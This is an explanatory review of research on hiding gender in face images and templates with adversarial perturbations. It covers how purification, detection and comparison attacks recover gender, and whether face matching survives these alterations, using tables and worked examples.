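IVORY uses Stable Diffusion 3, a publicly available image generator built on a transformer. The model compresses the picture before working on it, but otherwise follows the same steps. It also accepts a written instruction, which was "High Quality" for every picture. Nobody had to train the model on altered faces.

In the researchers' threat model, a user alters a picture with PGD, AutoAttack or Carlini-Wagner, and an adversary tries to read gender, ethnicity and age from it without knowing which attack the user chose. In the white-box tests, the user and the adversary have the same classifier, including its parameters. This makes the user's noise as effective as possible but does not help the adversary purify the picture. In the black-box tests, the user computes the noise with one network and the adversary classifies the purified picture with another.

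The classifiers were three convolutional networks (VGG16, SENet and MobileNetV3) and SwinFace, a transformer for face analysis. They were trained on VGGFace2, a collection of over three million pictures of more than 9,000 people, with added labels for ethnicity and age. The researchers tested gender and ethnicity on 170,000 VGGFace2 pictures of 500 people, and age on Adience, a varied collection of 26,580 pictures. They compared IVORY with adversarial training, with DiffPure run on an older version of Stable Diffusion, and with IMPRESS, a method designed to remove perturbations that artists add to stop image generators from copying their style.

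In the main result, PGD reduced VGG16's gender accuracy to 37.8%, and IVORY raised it to 96%. VGG16 reaches 96.85% on unaltered pictures, so the perturbation had almost no effect after IVORY cleaned the images. The table gives gender accuracy for the two networks that Shahriyar and colleagues examined most closely.

| Setting and attack | MobileNetV3: altered | After DiffPure | After IVORY | SwinFace: altered | After DiffPure | After IVORY |
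|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, PGD | 55.0% | 96.2% | 96.4% | 61.3% | 95.3% | 97.1% |
| White-box, AutoAttack | 53.2% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 56.7% | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| White-box, Carlini-Wagner | 49.2% | 94.6% | 96.5% | 44.0% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Black-box, PGD | 58.1% | 93.9% | 95.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| Black-box, AutoAttack | 59.6% | 91.6% | 92.4% | 89.7% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| Black-box, Carlini-Wagner | 51.2% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 88.2% | 91.7% | 94.8% |

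MobileNetV3's gender accuracy was close to chance before the images were cleaned, and cleaning raised it above 90% under every attack. DiffPure did nearly as well as IVORY, so the sceptics' case doesn't depend on one image generator.

In the black-box setting, IVORY raised accuracy by an average of 22.8 percentage points across gender, ethnicity and age. The average for gender alone was 21.3 points, with MobileNetV3 gaining about 38 and SwinFace only about 5. SwinFace gained little because the noise had barely fooled it. The user had computed the noise with VGG16 or SENet, and it transferred well to MobileNetV3, another convolutional network, but poorly to SwinFace, a transformer. An adversary with SwinFace could have read gender from about nine in ten of the altered pictures without cleaning them.

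IVORY is fast enough to use on large collections. On a powerful graphics processor, it took 2.2 to 2.9 seconds per picture, so one processor could clean a million pictures in about a month. IMPRESS took 300 to 400 seconds per picture, and the researchers tried it on only 250 pictures for each combination of task and attack.

Two details make these tests easier for the defences than they appear. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is exactly the same with DiffPure and IVORY as without them, which suggests that the researchers did not purify those pictures. An operator who can't tell which pictures were altered would have to purify them all, and might lose some accuracy on the unaltered ones. The PGD perturbations for gender may also have been very weak. The researchers adopted the limit of 15 grey levels from Carletti and colleagues, but list an ε of 0.005 for PGD, which on a scale from 0 to 1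 is only about 1.3 grey levels. This could explain why PGD left more than half of MobileNetV3's gender labels correct even in the white-box setting. Stronger perturbations might be harder to remove.

Shahriyar and colleagues did not test whether purified pictures still matched the right person. They used structural similarity to compare the pictures with the originals, and found that IVORY's output was slightly further from the original than the altered picture had been. With AutoAttack, IVORY's distance from the original was 0.034, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.071 for DiffPure. Purification therefore makes gender readable again without recovering the original image, and even a small change in appearance can alter the face template, which could affect matching. An operator can avoid this risk by purifying one copy for the gender classifier and giving the face matcher the picture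 as it arrived. The risk doesn't affect a data broker who only wants the gender label and doesn't need the face to match anyone.

### PrivacyProber and the detection of altered images

IVORY dealt only with added noise. In *PrivacyProber*, Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022) asked whether gender and other attributes can be recovered from pictures altered by other privacy methods, including networks that generate a new version of the face. The journal version, by Rot, Grm and colleagues (2024), adds a way to detect altered pictures.

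PrivacyProber transforms a protected picture and then runs an attribute classifier on the result. The transformations do not require the original photograph. One is inpainting, in which a network fills in missing parts of a face from their surroundings. Another rebuilds the whole picture from its basic structure, leaving out patterns that do not belong to that structure. A third removes the background.

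The researchers tested the framework on LFW, MUCT and Adience. It restored a considerable amount of the hidden information whichever privacy method had altered the picture, although the amount differed significantly between methods. The sceptics' case therefore also applies to methods that do more than add faint noise.

The detector builds on the same idea. If a cleaning step hardly changes the gender prediction, the picture is probably genuine. If the prediction changes a lot, someone has probably altered the picture. In an early form of the detector, the same researchers shrank each picture from 224 to 64 pixels across and enlarged it again with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail. They then compared the gender probabilities before (p) and after (q):

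score = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

The sum runs over "male" and "female". If a classifier gives an altered picture of a woman a 90% probability of "male" before this step and 20% after it, the score is about 2.5. If the probability of "male" for an ordinary picture of a man goes from 95% to 93%, the score is about 0.007.

For each combination of privacy method and image collection, the researchers mixed 698 altered images with 698 originals. The table gives the AUC for telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

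| Privacy method | LFW | MUCT | Adience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.629 |
| FGSM-based method | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.858 |
| FlowSAN, three networks | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.775 |
| FlowSAN, five networks | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.793 |

Detection is nearly perfect on LFW and MUCT. The score depends only on how the gender probabilities change, so this result also means that shrinking and enlarging a picture changed the gender reading much more for altered pictures than for originals, even with FlowSAN. Adience is harder because many of its pictures are of poor quality. When super-resolution improves a blurred original, it can also change the gender reading, which causes false alarms. The detector also missed altered pictures with visible artefacts that the cleaning step could not remove.

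The detector needs no examples of altered pictures. The researchers compared it with a second detector that does. When trained on FlowSAN pictures from LFW, the second detector was perfect on FlowSAN pictures from all three collections. When trained on the alterations of Chhabra and colleagues instead, it was close to guessing on FlowSAN pictures from MUCT, with AUCs of 0.52 and 0.53. Combining the first detector with the FlowSAN-trained one raised the AUC for FlowSAN pictures in Adience to almost 0.99. The AUC for the alterations of Chhabra and colleagues in Adience stayed at 0.64, because faint noise in a poor photograph remains hard to detect.

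An operator who can detect altered pictures knows which ones to clean, and with some privacy methods doesn't need to clean them at all. The method of Chhabra and colleagues makes its target classifier wrong nearly every time, so an observer who knows that a picture is altered can reverse the label. Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of originals and wrong about 95% of altered pictures, and a detector correctly identifies 90% of each. If their errors are independent, an observer who reverses the label of every flagged picture will get the gender right 86% of the time, whatever the share of altered pictures. FlowSAN with three networks resists this better because classifiers' average error on its pictures is close to 50%.

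### Perturbations trained to survive cleaning

Defenders of the privacy view can reply that most of the perturbations in these tests were easy to undo. PGD and Carlini-Wagner search for a change that fools a classifier, and neither calculation accounts for a program that later cleans the image. Someone who expects cleaning can include it in the calculation.

Yang and colleagues trained Invisible-Face, the tool that perturbs a small rectangle of the face, to resist this kind of defence. During training, they passed each altered picture through a network designed to remove the perturbation, and penalised the generator if a classifier could then predict the attributes. They varied the strength of this cleaning at random so that the generator would not adapt to a single version. Without this step, the perturbations resisted denoising much less well.

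They then simulated an adversary who has pairs of protected and unprotected pictures, and trained three denoising networks on these pairs to remove Invisible-Face's perturbations. The success rate, which counts a picture only if gender, age and race are all misclassified, fell by only about 10%. The transformations from PrivacyProber had mixed results, with a success rate of 69.7% after inpainting and 83.9% after reconstruction. Removing the background also weakened the protection somewhat, although the perturbation covers only the face.

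These results show that the sceptics' claim is too strong if it means that any cleaning works, since even an adversary who trained a denoiser on the right examples failed with most of the pictures. But an observer can again recover gender by reversing the label. All three attributes are wrong in 69.7% of the pictures after inpainting, so the reversed gender label will be right at least that often. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reversal is a theoretical concern for attributes with two values, but answer that their method lowers the classifier's confidence, which makes reversal harder, especially for someone without access to the model. Lower confidence doesn't help much, though, if the label is still usually wrong.

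The tests also omit the strongest defences. Yang and colleagues did not try purification by diffusion or train an attribute classifier on their protected pictures. Shahriyar and colleagues did not try IVORY on perturbations trained to survive cleaning. They warn that defences against adversarial examples have often failed against attacks designed specifically for them, and they list better ways of countering IVORY as future research. The two studies therefore don't show which method would prevail if they were tested against each other.

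A perturbation designed to survive diffusion would probably have to be more visible. Shahriyar and colleagues noticed that both IVORY and DiffPure left some odd patterns in place, for example on a forehead and a hat. They suspect the models treated these patterns as real features of the picture because the patterns were large enough to see. PriDSS, the later method by Rot and colleagues, deliberately makes changes of this kind by replacing skin texture with that of a generated face. This leaves no noise pattern for purification to remove, but a classifier trained on such pictures might still infer gender from the eyes, nose, mouth and hair, which PriDSS keeps.

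Other people can keep copies of a protected picture until a better purifier appears. IVORY used an image generator from 2024 to remove perturbations made by attacks from 2017 and 2020. Someone trying to fool a biometric system, by contrast, can study the operator's defences before submitting a photograph and keep trying until one gets through. Purification therefore threatens privacy more than it reassures an operator, who would have to test it against perturbations designed to defeat it.

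## Does face matching survive an attack on gender?

FlowSAN's alterations lowered the matchers' true match rate (TMR) by about 14 percentage points, although its training penalised changes to the template. Mirjalili and Ross's triangle-by-triangle search did not use the matcher, yet the matching curves changed little in most cases. FGSM and PGD are a better test of whether gender and identity overlap in the pixels, because their basic versions use only the gender classifier to choose which changes to make.

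### How flipping the label can move the template

Matching suffers when the direction that changes the gender score also moves the template. To see how an attack changes the score, suppose a picture has four pixels with values x = (0.52, 0.50, 0.51, 0.50), and the gender classifier multiplies them by the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and adds the results. The score is 0.52 − 0.50 + 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.03, which counts as "male" because it is above zero. FGSM with a step of 0.01 lowers the pixels with positive weights by 0.01 and raises the others by 0.01, giving (0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.51). The score drops to −0.01, and the label changes to "female".

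Suppose the matcher's template has only two numbers. Feature A uses the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), and feature B uses (1, −1, 0, 0). Feature A stays at 0.01 because the four changes cancel. Feature B's weights for the first two pixels have the same signs as the gender weights, so the changes to both pixels lower it, from 0.02 to 0. The cosine similarity between the old template (0.01, 0.02) and the new one (0.01, 0) is only 0.45.

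Other changes to the same picture do less damage:

| Change | Gender score | Feature A | Feature B | Similarity to the original template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| All four pixels by 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.45 |
| All four pixels by 0.008 | −0.002 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.75 |
| Third pixel down and fourth up by 0.016 | −0.002 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

A step of 0.008 is just enough to flip the label, and it leaves the template closer to the original. Changing only the third and fourth pixels doesn't move the template at all, but finding that change requires knowing the matcher's weights, and those two pixels have to change twice as much. Chhabra and colleagues look for changes of this kind in real networks by adding a match term to their search, and Mirjalili and colleagues do so by training a semi-adversarial network.

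In general, if the gender weights are wᵢ and a matcher feature has the weights vᵢ, FGSM changes the feature by

Δ = −ε · Σ vᵢ · sign(wᵢ)

for a face labelled male, and by the opposite amount for one labelled female. In a deep network, gradients take the place of the weights, and the formula is only approximate.

When an image has many pixels, even a slight overlap between a feature's weights and the gender weights matters. A grey-scale photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. If the feature's weights are all 1 or −1 and their signs match those of the gender weights only by chance, the numbers of matching and non-matching pixels typically differ by about 224, so nearly all the changes cancel. If the signs match for 52.5% of the pixels, the difference is about 2,500, and the feature moves about eleven times as far.

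*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) finds that a perturbation is more likely to work on another model when the two models' gradients point in similar directions and when the target's gradient is large. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) supports the point about size. In its tests on Adience face images against a VGG16 network, altered images with larger gradients on the target tended to transfer better, regardless of the attack. This research compares models that do the same task, but the formula behind the two conditions applies to any two models. A matcher whose template reacts strongly to small pixel changes is therefore more at risk from an attack on a gender classifier.

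An attack usually has some room to avoid the overlap between gender and identity cues. For small changes to the original picture, keeping a template of 512 numbers fixed rules out at most 512 of the 50,176 independent ways to change the pixels. The exception is a gender classifier that takes the template as its input, because its answer can't change unless the template does. Removing every trace of gender is also much harder than fooling one classifier. Peter Rot, who worked on PrivacyProber and PriDSS, told Computer Vision News (2024) that modifying all the gender cues in a face can leave an image with no identity information.

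Li, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Sibling-Attack*, give indirect evidence that real networks overlap. They altered photographs so that unfamiliar face recognition models would mistake one person for another. In tests on 1,000 pairs from LFW, perturbations computed on two recognition models fooled a third model 75.8% or 89.3% of the time, depending on which two they used. Combining a recognition model with one that predicts facial attributes raised the rate to 97.6%. Replacing the attribute model with one that locates points on the face lowered it to 52.0%, so a second model does not help merely because it works on faces.

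The overlap also helped attacks on attributes. Adding a recognition model to such an attack changed an unfamiliar attribute model's predictions by 6% to 9% more than attacking attributes alone. These results show that attributes and identity share directions in the image. But Li and colleagues allowed changes of up to 40 grey levels and deliberately pulled the template towards another person's, so their results don't show how much a faint attack on gender would harm a match.

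### From a gender classifier to a face recogniser

Adversarial perturbations often transfer between models trained for the same task. In *Transferability Analysis of an Adversarial Attack on Gender Classification to Face Recognition*, Rezgui and Bassit (2021) tested whether a perturbation made to fool a gender classifier could also harm face recognition when the two models had the same architecture and took the same kind of input.

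They first attacked a gender classifier built on VGG16, using FGSM with full access to its parameters, and compared several defences. They then used the altered images for a black-box attack on a face recognition network with the same architecture. Although the two networks had been trained independently, the attack on gender also impaired face recognition.

A lower match score is a problem for someone who wants to hide their gender but still be recognised, and it could also expose an attacker.

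A defence for the gender classifier would not necessarily help the matcher. If the operator hardens the classifier with adversarial training, the matcher still receives the altered picture. Cleaning the picture first could help both, but it has to be thorough. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) warns that any remaining noise can grow as it passes through a network's layers.

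Using VGG16 for both networks probably made transfer more likely. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks that classify everyday images, testing perturbations made on each one against the other 17. Perturbations made on VGG networks transferred especially well, while those made on most of the newer networks seemed to work mainly within the same family of architectures. If this also holds between gender classification and face recognition, a gender attack computed on a non-VGG network may do less harm to a matcher from a different family.

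In *Transferability analysis of adversarial attacks on gender classification to face recognition*, Rezgui, Bassit and Veldhuis (2022) extended the experiment to ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network. They used two white-box attacks on the gender classifier and tested one defence. They evaluated face verification on pairs of images altered at the same strength and on pairs altered at different strengths.

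FGSM again transferred to the face recogniser when both images had the same strength of perturbation. The other attack did not transfer. Rezgui, Bassit and Veldhuis took this as support for using fast attacks that need no training to hide gender while keeping the face recognisable. Their conclusion is more hopeful than the one from 2021, but the FGSM results of the two studies agree.

### An attack with the name of a defence

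In the abstract of the 2022 article, the researchers call the attack that did not transfer a "pixel-guided denoiser", which is normally the name of a defence. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes this defence as a network that turns an altered image back into a clean one. Developers train it to minimise the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the original image.

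The initials match those of projected gradient descent (PGD), so somebody most likely spelled out the abbreviation wrongly. Two details in the abstract fit this. The researchers count two white-box attacks, but FGSM would be the only one if the other method were a denoiser. They also recommend attacks that need no training, and a denoiser has to be trained.

If the pictures had passed through a denoiser, the attack might have failed to transfer to the face recogniser only because denoising removed the adversarial noise, in which case the result would not support using the attack to protect privacy. If the attack was PGD, the result means that a stronger attack on the gender classifier can do less harm to the face recogniser than a simple one.

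This fits other findings on transfer. In the comparison of 18 networks, FGSM images transferred at least as well as those from its iterative version, which is closely related to PGD. The iterative attack transferred better with fewer steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) gives a likely reason. After the first few steps, the gradients of the attacked model and an unfamiliar model increasingly diverge, so each further step fits the perturbation more closely to the attacked model and helps less against the unfamiliar one.

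Attackers normally regard poor transfer between models as a weakness because they want to fool as many models as possible, but it helps someone who wants to fool a gender classifier without affecting the face matcher. The evidence comes from networks that perform the same task, so applying it to a gender classifier and a matcher is an extrapolation. But the gradients of these two models probably have less in common than those of networks that share a task, so similarly poor transfer is plausible.

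The size of the perturbation may also contribute, because two attacks with the same limit ε can change a picture by different amounts. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, whereas PGD can move pixels by less. If PGD's changes were spread evenly between −ε and ε, their overall size, measured by the ℓ2 norm, would be about 58% of FGSM's.

Strength matters for FGSM too. Larger steps transferred better in the comparison of 18 networks, but beyond a certain point they may gain nothing against the gender classifier. In *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy with Mutual Information-Based Image Attacks*, Rezgui, Strisciuglio and Veldhuis (2024) tried strengths of up to 0.3 on classifiers that predict gender from ArcFace templates. A strength of 0.015 was enough for FGSM to bring the classifier it attacked to its lowest accuracy. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is about 4 grey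 levels, compared with about 77 for a strength of 0.3. Going further only adds noise that may spoil the match.

The 2024 paper also describes the 2022 results more mildly, as showing that two white-box attacks had "little effect" on verification. This can be consistent with the transfer of FGSM if the loss in verification performance was measurable but small. An operator would need to know how large the loss is at the threshold in use, since a few extra rejections per thousand travellers would matter much less than a few per hundred.

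### Altered enrolment photographs can hide the damage

A passport gate compares a new picture with an unaltered enrolment photograph. Comparing two altered pictures is a different test, because if the attack shifts both templates in the same direction by the same amount, the distance between them doesn't change.

An invented example, in which each template has two numbers, shows how matching can fail. A woman's enrolment photograph has the template (−0.4, 0.3), and her new photograph has (−0.4, 0.5). A man's enrolment photograph has (0.4, 0.5). The matcher accepts pairs that are no more than 0.25 apart. An attack on gender moves the first number by 0.3 towards the other gender.

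| Photographs altered | Woman's new photograph and her own enrolment | Woman's new photograph and the man's enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, accepted | 0.80, rejected |
| Only the new one | 0.36, rejected | 0.50, rejected |
| All, at equal strength | 0.20, accepted | 0.20, accepted |
| All, with enrolment at a third of the strength | 0.28, rejected | 0.40, rejected |

If the enrolled photographs are clean, the system rejects the woman. If all the photographs are altered equally, it accepts her both as herself and as the man, because the attack has made photographs of men and women more alike. An experimenter who tested only same-person pairs would miss this false match and think matching had survived.

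When the two photographs are altered at different strengths, the result falls between these cases, because the shift they share cancels only in part. A clean enrolment photograph counts as one altered at strength zero.

Real attacks don't move every template in the same way. FGSM computes a new pattern for each photograph, so the shift has a part common to both pictures of a person and a part that differs. Suppose the common part has length c and the individual parts each have length e. Suppose also that the individual parts are unrelated to each other and to the rest of the template. Altering both pictures then adds about 2e² to the squared distance between them, while altering only one, as with clean enrolment, adds c² + e². Clean enrolment is therefore the harder test if c is larger than e, and the easier one if c is smaller.

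In the 2022 result, FGSM harmed verification when both pictures were altered at equal strength. Any shift common to two pictures of the same person should cancel in that comparison, so the harm must have come from shifts specific to each picture, from different people moving closer together, or from both. The loss could be larger or smaller at a passport gate, where an altered new picture is compared with a clean one. PGD, if that was the other attack, could look harmless when both pictures are altered and still shift a new picture away from a clean one.

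Both comparisons have practical uses. A database owner who alters every picture, including those taken later for recognition, needs to know whether altered pictures match each other. Someone who submits an altered picture to a police or passport system needs it to match a clean one. A gym that stores altered pictures of its members but takes ordinary ones at the entrance also needs the two kinds to match.

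Rezgui, Strisciuglio and Veldhuis applied their attack to all the images before measuring verification, so the small rise they found in the equal error rate (EER) apparently comes from comparing altered images with each other. Chhabra and colleagues matched altered images with originals, which is closer to the passport case. They found only a small effect on recognition, which is good evidence that matching can survive when the enrolled image is unaltered. But their method includes a term that preserves the match, and the matchers they tested, OpenFace and VGGFace, are now old. An attack that ignores identity might harm matching more, and a current matcher might respond differently.

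### A test that would settle the question

A more conclusive experiment would reproduce the passport case with current software:

1. Enrol one unaltered photograph of each person, and alter a different photograph of the same person.
2. Make the alterations with FGSM and PGD at several strengths, and record how often each fools the gender classifier.
3. Match the pictures with several current matchers, including some whose architecture differs from the gender classifier's.
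4. Set each matcher's threshold on unaltered photographs, at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 or lower, and keep it there.
5. Repeat the test with random noise of the same strength.

One should record the gender errors and compare FGSM and PGD at strengths where they fool the gender classifier equally often, because an attack that preserves the match but flips few gender labels achieves little. Adding a match term could then show how much of the damage to matching it prevents on matchers it was not optimised for.

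The fixed threshold matters because an operator chooses it before any altered picture arrives. An equal error rate calculated from altered pairs uses a new threshold fitted to those pairs, which can hide a general fall in match scores. The test should report both the false match rate and the true match rate on altered pictures.

A strict match threshold can also change the result. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* compared two methods that hide gender in templates, PE-MIU and PFRNet. Overall, verification was only slightly worse than with unprotected templates, but at FMRs below 0.1%, PE-MIU's matching performance was up to seven times lower than PFRNet's. These methods change the template instead of the image, but altering the image could also hurt matching at strict thresholds more than overall results show.

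The usual LFW test is too small to measure this. It has 3,000 different-person pairs, so a single false match gives an FMR of one in 3,000. But LFW contains 5,749 people, and comparing one picture of each person with one of every other person would give about 16.5 million pairs. At an FMR of one in 10,000, about 1,650 of them would match, which is enough to set the threshold fairly precisely. The test would also need a harder collection, because modern matchers make few errors on LFW.

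Random noise is a useful control because any change to an image can lower its match score. In their gender tests, Rezgui, Strisciuglio and Veldhuis moved each pixel up or down at random by the same ε as FGSM. Unlike FGSM, this noise did not significantly reduce the gender classifier's accuracy. If the attack lowered match scores more than random noise did, that would suggest it changes the image in directions the matcher also uses.

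If PGD flipped most gender labels and caused no more failed matches than random noise, a person could fool a gender classifier and still be recognised without using a face matcher to compute the changes to their image. If it caused clearly more, they would have to include a matcher in the calculation and hope that the image would also match on the matcher actually used at the gate.

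## Can gender be removed while identity is kept?

A gender classifier can fail on a picture that still contains a great deal of information about gender. One can measure in bits how much its labels reveal. If men and women are equally common, someone who learns a person's gender gains one bit. If the classifier also makes mistakes equally often on both, each label supplies

I = 1 + e·log₂ e + (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

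bits, where e is the error rate. The result is 1 when the classifier is always right, and also when it is always wrong, since an observer can then reverse every label. It is 0 only at an error rate of 50%.

On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the IntraFace classifier mislabelled 33.4% of the original pictures and 72.5% of the pictures altered by the first semi-adversarial network. By this formula, its labels carried 0.08 bits before the alteration and 0.15 bits after it, though the exact figures would differ because LFW has more men than women. The alteration made the labels more informative to anyone who knew that most of them were wrong. An observer could easily discover this with 25 altered pictures of people whose gender they know, because the classifier would mislabel most of the pictures in about 99% of such samples.

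The goal is therefore to bring the gender classifier's accuracy to chance. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) reflect this in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* by measuring leakage as the classifier's accuracy or its error rate, whichever is larger.

A gender classifier that performs at chance is weak evidence that gender has been removed, because a different classifier may succeed. Öztürk and colleagues tried LEACE, a method that changes templates so that no linear classifier can predict an attribute from them. A linear classifier's balanced accuracy on gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network trained on the same changed templates reached 96.0%, compared with 95.8% before the change. A classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the information that remains. At chance the bound is zero, which holds for any template. At a balanced accuracy of 96%, the templates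 must still carry at least 0.76 bits about gender.

Removing gender requires more than fooling one existing classifier, because every classifier must fail, including any trained later on the altered data.

### Lowering the information in the template

In their 2024 paper, Rezgui and colleagues aimed at removal. They altered images so that the templates computed from them would reveal less about gender. Their attack is a variant of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

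x* = x − ε·sign(∇Î(f(x); y))

Here f(x) is the template that an ArcFace network computes from the image x, y is the person's gender, and Î is an estimate of the mutual information between the two, the amount that one reveals about the other. To obtain the estimate, the researchers trained a small network q to predict gender from templates and then calculated

Î = (1/N) Σᵢ [ln q(yᵢ | f(xᵢ)) − (1/N) Σⱼ ln q(yⱼ | f(xᵢ))]

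over N people. The first term is large when q gives a high probability to person i's own gender. The second is the average of what q would score if it had to predict everybody else's gender from person i's template. If q is undecided, the two terms are equal and the estimate is zero. If q gives every person's true gender a probability of 90% and the group is balanced, the estimate is ln 0.9 − (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2, or about 1.10. That is more than the 0.69 (one bit in natural logarithms) that gender can hold, because the method estimates an upper bound.

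The researchers call the attack black-box because it uses no parameters of the classifier they test it on, but q is itself a gender classifier. With only two labels, person i's part of the estimate is proportional to ln q(own gender) − ln q(other gender), and lowering it moves each pixel in the same direction as FGSM against q would. The attack is therefore equivalent to FGSM against a substitute classifier, and the formula does not make it stop at 50%.

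Rezgui and colleagues tested it in two ways. In one test, they used a gender classifier trained only on templates of unaltered images. In the other, they trained three new classifiers on templates of altered images and averaged their accuracy. Only the second test shows how much gender information remains. The table gives its results on LFW, AgeDB (570 people pictured at very different ages), and ColorFeret (994 people pictured under controlled conditions). The table also includes IVE and Multi-IVE, two methods that delete parts of the template.

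| | LFW: gender accuracy | LFW: EER | AgeDB: gender accuracy | AgeDB: EER | ColorFeret: gender accuracy | ColorFeret: EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.96% | 0.483% | 93.36% | 5.076% | 94.60% | 0.822% |
| Altered images | 75.93% | 0.616% | 87.02% | 6.003% | 76.46% | 1.173% |
| IVE | 75.32% | 1.56% | 89.92% | 10.88% | 85.14% | 1.67% |
| Multi-IVE | 75.62% | 2.92% | 87.42% | 10.91% | 75.22% | 3.07% |

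For a similar level of privacy, altering the image raised the equal error rate (EER) much less than deleting parts of the template did. But the retrained classifiers stayed far above chance. On ColorFeret, their accuracy of 76.46% corresponds to about 0.21 bits of information about gender, down from 0.70. On AgeDB, the attack achieved little. These accuracies may somewhat overstate what the templates reveal about strangers, because the paper does not mention using different people to train and test the classifiers.

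The best perturbation strengths were also tiny, with ε at 0.00245 for LFW and ColorFeret and 0.00367 for AgeDB. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, these values are about 0.6 and 0.9 of a grey level. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so saving the picture would round every change up to a full level. If pixels are scaled from −1 to 1, saving would round the changes down to zero and erase the perturbation. The attack is therefore better suited to a system that computes the template immediately after altering a picture than to someone uploading a photograph.

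### Why stronger noise made gender easier to read

As the noise strength ε increased, the fixed classifier's accuracy fell sharply. But above a very low ε, the retrained classifiers were generally more accurate on altered images than they had been on the originals. Rezgui and colleagues suggest that the retrained classifiers learned to recognise the noise itself.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a template is a single number, with women's values centred on −1 and men's on 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. An attack moves each person's value a distance s towards the other gender.

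| Distance moved | Centre for women | Centre for men | Fixed classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 7% | 93% |

At a distance of 1, the groups coincide and no classifier can tell them apart. Beyond that, they swap places and separate again, and at 2.5 they are further apart than at the start. The fixed classifier still labels points on the left as women, so it appears thoroughly fooled, but a retrained classifier learns the new positions. Real templates have hundreds of numbers, and the attack moves each person differently, so the groups may not coincide completely at any strength. That would explain why the retrained classifiers' accuracy never came close to 50%.

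If the two genders swap places, mixing altered and unaltered pictures should help, because each gender would then appear on both sides. On AgeDB, with the strongest perturbation (ε = 0.3), the retrained classifiers reached 89.03% accuracy when every image was altered and 83.31% when half were. The first figure is below the 93.32% for unaltered images, so stronger noise did not always make gender easier to read than in the originals. On the other two collections, a faint perturbation of every picture hid gender better than any mixture. A mixture also protects less if the observer can detect which pictures were altered.

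### Finding the gender of a protected template by comparison

Other methods change the template instead of the image. PFRNet trains a network to split each template into an identity part and a gender part, and stores only the identity part. PE-MIU cuts the template into blocks and shuffles them at random. The system then has to work out which blocks correspond before it can compare two templates.

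Osorio-Roig and colleagues, in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, found a way to read gender from both. The attacker has one protected template and can run the protection software, without needing to know how it works:

1. Collect pictures of other people, with equal numbers of men and women and one picture per person.
2. Run them through the same protection.
3. Compare the stolen template with each of them.
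4. Average the ten highest scores against men and the ten highest against women, and choose the gender with the higher average.

This works because matchers tend to give pairs of different people higher scores when both are the same gender, and the difference is clearest among the highest scores. To keep matching accurate, a protection method has to preserve high scores for pairs that scored high before. Some of those pairs are strangers who look alike, and most such pairs are the same gender.

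The researchers compared this attack with ordinary classifiers trained on the protected templates. The attacker's pictures always came from a different collection than the stolen templates.

| Protection | Attacker's pictures | Stolen templates | Best ordinary classifier | Comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | LFW | Adience | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| PFRNet | Adience | CelebA | 63.2% | 81.4% |
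| PFRNet | CelebA | Adience | 86.0% | 72.4% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | Adience | 64.1% | 90.4% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | LFW | 63.1% | 89.0% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | LFW | 57.6% | 93.9% |

Against PE-MIU, the attack does much better than an ordinary classifier. Shuffling confuses an ordinary classifier, which expects each number to have a fixed position, but the attack uses the system's own comparison, which puts the blocks back in order. It found the right gender 88.7% of the time on average across all the collections. PFRNet was already weak against ordinary classifiers, and in one case an ordinary classifier did better than the attack. In that case, the attacker used pictures from CelebA, the collection used to train PFRNet, and the researchers expected this to put the attacker at a disadvantage.

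The attack needs very little data. Using only the best match, it was right in 85.2% of cases for PE-MIU and 74.9% for PFRNet.

### Does a template that fixes identity also fix gender?

Osorio-Roig and colleagues show that two methods failed, and Öztürk and colleagues argue that complete removal is impossible in principle. They reason that a template R which identifies a person also fixes the gender label C, so the remaining uncertainty about gender, H(C | R), is zero. For R to reveal nothing about gender, H(C | R) would have to equal H(C), the uncertainty without the template, which is above zero in any group with both genders. No template can meet both conditions, so they conclude that removing gender must reduce matching accuracy.

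The mathematics is correct, but it applies only to an observer who can look the person up. A system could give each person a random number and recognise them perfectly by it. Someone with a list of numbers and names could then find out the gender of anyone on the list, but would learn nothing from a number that isn't on it.

Öztürk and colleagues measure leakage, the attacker's success at predicting gender, only on people whose templates the attacker has not seen. For one setting of their method, a neural network predicted gender with 88.7% accuracy for the people it had been trained on, but with a balanced accuracy of only 51.7% for people it had not seen. The theoretical limit therefore does not rule out near-complete protection for people whose templates the attacker has not seen.

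Face recognition can't use random numbers, because two photographs of a person never produce exactly the same template. The system needs similar faces to have similar templates, and the comparison attack exploits this. This makes it plausible that hiding gender from strangers also reduces matching accuracy, but nobody in this literature has proved it.

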